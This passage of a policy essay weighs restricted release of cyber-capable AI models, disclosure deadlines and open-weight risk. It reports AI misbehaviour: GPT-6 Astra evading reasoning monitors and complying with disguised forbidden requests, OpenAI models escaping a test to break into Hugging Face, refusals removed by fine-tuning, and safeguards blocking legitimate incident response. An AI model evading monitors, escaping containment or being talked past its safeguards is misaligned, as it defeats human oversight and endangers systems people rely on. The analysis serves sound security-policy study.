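| Half-life of 10 days instead of 30 | 299 | 252 | 5.6% |
| Four-month head start | 401 | 267 | 6.0% |
| Seven-month head start | 700 | 559 | 12.5% |
| 5 patches a week, as the ledger implies | 65 | 38 | 0.8% |
| 230 patches a week | 2,990 | 1,742 | 39% |

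The benefit of restricting a model depends most on how fast flaws are patched. A developer that restricted its model until open models caught up would gain about twice as much from a seven-month lag as from a four-month one, but patching ten times as fast would increase the benefit tenfold. That rate is ambitious for volunteers, though customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool fixed about 700 flaws a week in their own code. In the base case, three months of patching would clear less than a twentieth of the queue, and the queue would still grow because Anthropic has been sending about 149 new reports a week.

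The order of repairs matters too. If a tenth of the flaws account for 80 per cent of the danger and maintainers patch those first, the same 299 patches would remove about 31 per cent of the danger instead of 3.9 per cent. This depends on identifying the dangerous flaws correctly, so a developer may achieve more by paying for triage than by extending the restriction by a month.

The developer also has to weigh the head start against its cost. It should extend the restriction by another month if:

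Extra monthly harm from release × share of that harm from attackers with no substitute > monthly benefits forgone

Suppose releasing a model would add $30 million of harm a month and restricting it costs users $12 million a month (both figures are invented). The restriction is worth keeping while more than 40 per cent of the harm would come from attackers who have no other suitable model. At first, almost all of the harm would come from these attackers. Once open models catch up, their share might fall to 30 per cent, and the developer should release the model. The developer could offer hosted access from the first day if it had good evidence that safeguards would reliably block 80 per cent of the extra harm, since only $6 million a month would remain.

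### The 90-plus-45-day policy

A developer that uses its model to find software flaws also has to decide when to publish them. In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues said in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that they had found thousands of serious flaws but could discuss few of them, because almost none had been patched. They promised to release the documents behind their claims within 135 days of reporting each flaw. This gave the maintainer 90 days to write a patch and users another 45 to install it before full technical details appeared. For a flaw reported on 7 April, the deadline was 20 August.

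Until then, Anthropic publishes a cryptographic commitment to each finding. It runs the document describing the finding through a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, but even a tiny change gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly recover the text from the string. When Anthropic later publishes the document, anyone can compute its hash and check that it matches. The ledger held 7,349 such commitments on 2 November.

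A matching hash proves that Anthropic had the document when it published the hash and has not altered the document since. It doesn't prove that the flaw is serious, or that Anthropic committed to every finding. The ledger's "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared, so an outsider who wants proof of the date has to keep an old copy of the ledger.

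Anthropic has had trouble keeping to its deadlines for disclosing vulnerabilities. In June, VulnCheck counted ten findings that the company had still not disclosed after the 90-day limit. In November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity flaws were still unpublished after their deadline, and gave their maintainers 30 more days. Publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, but if Anthropic keeps postponing publication, maintainers have less reason to take the next deadline seriously.

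The same announcement shortened the deadlines for future reports.

| Deadline | Reports before 2027 | Reports from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| High- or critical-severity flaw | 90 days | 30 days |
| Other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| Full details after a patch | 45 days | 30 days |
| Escalation to an outside coordinator if the maintainer does not reply | 30 days | 15 days |
| Flaw already under attack | 7 days | 7 days |

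Anthropic's reason is that models now help write patches, and that when one model finds a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. To illustrate with invented figures, if attackers have a 2 per cent chance of rediscovering a flaw each month, they have a 6 per cent chance of finding it within three months. If the monthly chance is 20 per cent, the three-month chance is 49 per cent. Cutting the deadline from three months to one therefore helps much more when rediscovery is common, but only if the patch comes sooner. If the maintainer misses the one-month deadline and Anthropic publishes anyway, the chance that attackers know about the flaw rises from 20 per cent to 100 per cent.

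ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who warned that under similar plans at Google, maintainers would "burn out and give up". Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* addresses part of this objection. A maintainer who is making progress can get 14 more days, and Anthropic tries to agree on a sustainable pace before sending many reports to one project. The short deadlines do not apply to findings that no person has reviewed.

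Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days, is shortening its disclosure deadline more slowly than Anthropic. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, Project Zero's deadline will fall from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. It will apply the same deadline to every flaw because it thinks severity does not affect how likely attackers are to find one. But severity does affect how much harm attackers can do with a flaw once they find it, so Anthropic has good reason to give maintainers less time to fix the worst flaws, even if Project Zero is right about discovery.

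### Releasing GPT-6 Astra in parts

OpenAI's policy for dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, has a level called Critical. A model reaches this level in cyber security if it can develop working zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model at this level.

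Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, but its training data might have contained some of the answers. OpenAI therefore built a test from 20 more recent browser flaws, during which Astra found and used two zero-days. In expert-led tests, Astra also got through a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer the browser was running on.

The release began two days later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that selected organisations received the model first, with paying users and developers to follow within days. OpenAI limited advanced security work to a small group of testers, and verified defenders were to get access next through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else got the same model with stricter limits, which were tighter still for accounts OpenAI judged high-risk.

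OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, mainly to strengthen its own safeguards, whereas Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview gave other companies time to repair their software. The safety of Astra's release therefore depends much more on whether OpenAI's safeguards work. In OpenAI's tests, Astra still complied with 8.5 per cent of disguised requests for forbidden help. A refusal rate that sounds high gives little protection by itself against an attacker who keeps rewording a request. If ten rewordings were independent, at least one would succeed 59 per cent of the time. The real figure should be lower, because the rewordings are not independent and OpenAI also uses classifiers to look for misuse and can act against accounts.

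These safeguards also inconvenience legitimate users. OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes interrupt harmless work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. OpenAI itself judged that the remaining risk was low enough, although it had a commercial interest in releasing the model. Its *Safety overview* (2026) still discloses that Astra sometimes evaded the monitors that read its reasoning when testers told it to, and that it did so more often than its predecessor.

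OpenAI can still tighten access if the safeguards fail. In November it took the same approach with GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work and also rated Critical. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that OpenAI first released the model to selected customers of Daybreak Red, a programme for authorised attack testing, and planned to extend it to the programme's other customers. However, if open models again catch up in 4 to 7 months, a model with Astra's skills will become available for anyone to download at some point between January and April 2027, and OpenAI's controls will not apply to it.

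### Testing gpt-oss at its worst

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of a weaker model, gpt-oss, a step it could not reverse. Most developers of open-weight models had tested how often the released version refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that a determined attacker would modify the model first, so they tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before its release.

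The imagined adversary had strong technical skills and millions of dollars for computing but could not build the model from scratch. One round of extra training removed almost all of the model's refusals and left its general abilities intact. Further training was meant to make it better at biology and at attacking computers.

After the extra training, gpt-oss still scored below OpenAI's o3 on nearly all tests. OpenAI had already judged o3, a closed model, to be below its High level, the one beneath Critical. The training improved the model's performance in biology but hardly at all in hacking. No version of gpt-oss completed a simulated network without hints, mostly because it managed its time and tools badly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75 per cent of professional-level hacking challenges. An attacker could make that many attempts on a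 private copy of a program, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

In biology, at least one existing open-weight model usually scored about as well as the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to release, so Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing it would add little risk. They had not given rival models the same extra training, which probably made those models look weaker and gpt-oss's contribution look larger, so the comparison was cautious in that respect. The estimate of gpt-oss's absolute ability was less cautious, because the researchers used simple tools and small training sets.

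Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying on marginal risk alone, because small increases add up. A comparison with existing open models gets easier to pass each time somebody publishes a stronger one. By late 2026, a developer could point to GLM-5.3 and argue that releasing another model with the same hacking skill would change almost nothing. Because the developer might well be right about its own release, it should also set an absolute limit before seeing the results.

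### Who benefits from publication

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to judge whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. Attackers gain little from knowledge that they would have found anyway or cannot use, so those who gain most are skilled enough to apply it but not to discover it themselves. Defenders gain if publication tells them something new and draws more people into looking for a solution, provided that an effective solution exists and is easy to spread.

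By these criteria, disclosing software flaws usually helps defenders, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and many computers install it automatically. Flaws in physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that much AI misuse would be similarly hard to prevent because it exploits social habits. For example, when criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, they relied on people's tendency to trust a familiar voice, which no software update can remove. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security more often than publishing software flaws does.

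The events of 2026 weaken their contrast by making software look more like the locks. The argument for disclosure depends on a patch arriving soon and spreading easily, which doesn't happen for a flaw in a four-year queue or in an old hospital scanner. Capable models also widen the Goldilocks zone, because attackers need less skill to use what they read. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. Engineers at an AI company aren't typical novices, but the hospital gang could well be in the zone now.

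### The dispute over restricted access

Critics say that restricting release keeps the best tools from most of the people who need them. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Aspen Digital reports that safeguards on commercial models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help investigating the attack, so its staff used the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own computers. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, some security researchers say that Daybreak Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed.

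Another complaint is that a private company chooses who gets protection first. Large American firms dominated the first group in Project Glasswing. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports that participants initially had to keep their discoveries confidential, and that Anthropic relaxed this rule after critics said it left smaller organisations exposed.

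Supporters answer that releasing a model to everyone at once gives defenders little head start, since attackers would begin on the same day. Carlini and colleagues expect powerful models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as earlier automated tools for finding flaws did. But they think attackers could have the advantage in the meantime if developers release models carelessly.

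Who is right depends partly on what the excluded defender needs. When Mozilla uses Mythos Preview to repair Firefox, a hospital that uses Firefox benefits without having the model, so giving early access to the makers of widely used software protects many people outside the chosen group. But Mozilla can't check the hospital's network or investigate a break-in there. The hospital needs a capable model itself for that work, and it needs approval before an emergency. The Hugging Face case is therefore a stronger argument for verifying defenders in advance than for giving everyone the same access.

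In *Beyond Glasswing*, an article in the law and security publication Lawfare, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) argue that both sides pay too much attention to who may use a model. They accept that restricting access gives people more time to prepare, though it also delays benefits, reduces transparency and divides those who have access from those who don't. But they compare it to a pandemic lockdown, which achieves little unless somebody develops and distributes a vaccine in the meantime. Access to a powerful model does little for a water utility that has nobody to run it.

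They want governments to help choose which defenders to prioritise, pay for turning models into usable tools, and send engineers to organisations that lack them. One American programme is already spending more than $40 million on tools that find and repair flaws in hospital systems. The calculation of the three-month head start supports their argument, since a higher rate of patching improved the result far more than a longer restriction did. But they think open models trail by only eight months, and recruiting engineers and testing tools in hospitals could easily take longer than that.

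In early October, Lambert argued that publishing Mythos Preview's weights in April would have been more or less fine. At the end of the month, he explained that he had meant there would be more attacks and a lot of expensive repair work, but no collapse of public infrastructure. He was replying to warnings like the podcaster Rob Wiblin's that the model would be "an actual disaster" in criminal hands. Lambert now thinks "fine" undersells the disruption for anyone who was not already expecting it, and he gives more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability.

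Lambert also points out that the Firefox exploit Epoch AI made with GLM-5.3 works only if the victim visits a website the attacker has prepared. This is a reasonable objection to the most alarming predictions, but it does little to show that releasing the weights in April would have been wise. Even if the release had only sped up existing attacks, defenders would have had less time to prepare, and nobody could have withdrawn the model if he turned out to be wrong.

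### Restraint when rivals are months behind

Developers often argue that holding back is pointless because somebody else will soon publish the same thing. The two Brown students who replicated GPT-2 wanted to show this. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should leave this argument out of the decision and ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow.

Suppose five developers reach a capability one month apart. If the first holds back and the second releases at once, the first has delayed public access by only one month. If all five wait six months after their own discovery, the public gets the capability six months after the first discovery. Each developer can therefore truthfully say that its own restraint achieves little, even though together they could make the delay six times as long.

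A developer cannot make its rivals follow the rule. If it expects them to release anyway, it should estimate the benefit of holding back from how far behind they actually are. A lag of 4 to 7 months can give defenders several months, which is enough to repair the most dangerous flaws if maintainers have the staff. If rivals are only two weeks behind, the developer would gain almost nothing by waiting and would do better to help defenders directly. Its example may also influence others. Z.ai gave security partners access to GLM-5.3 two weeks before publishing the weights, although that is a short head start and the company may have had its own reasons.

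Governments could make restraint less dependent on goodwill, but restricting one company, like voluntary restraint by one company, leaves other companies' models available. Aspen Digital describes how the US Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models in June 2026 because someone had reported a way around their safeguards, then lifted the restriction 18 days later. Anthropic then published tests of the same method on less capable commercial models, which raised the question of what the restriction had achieved while those models stayed on sale.
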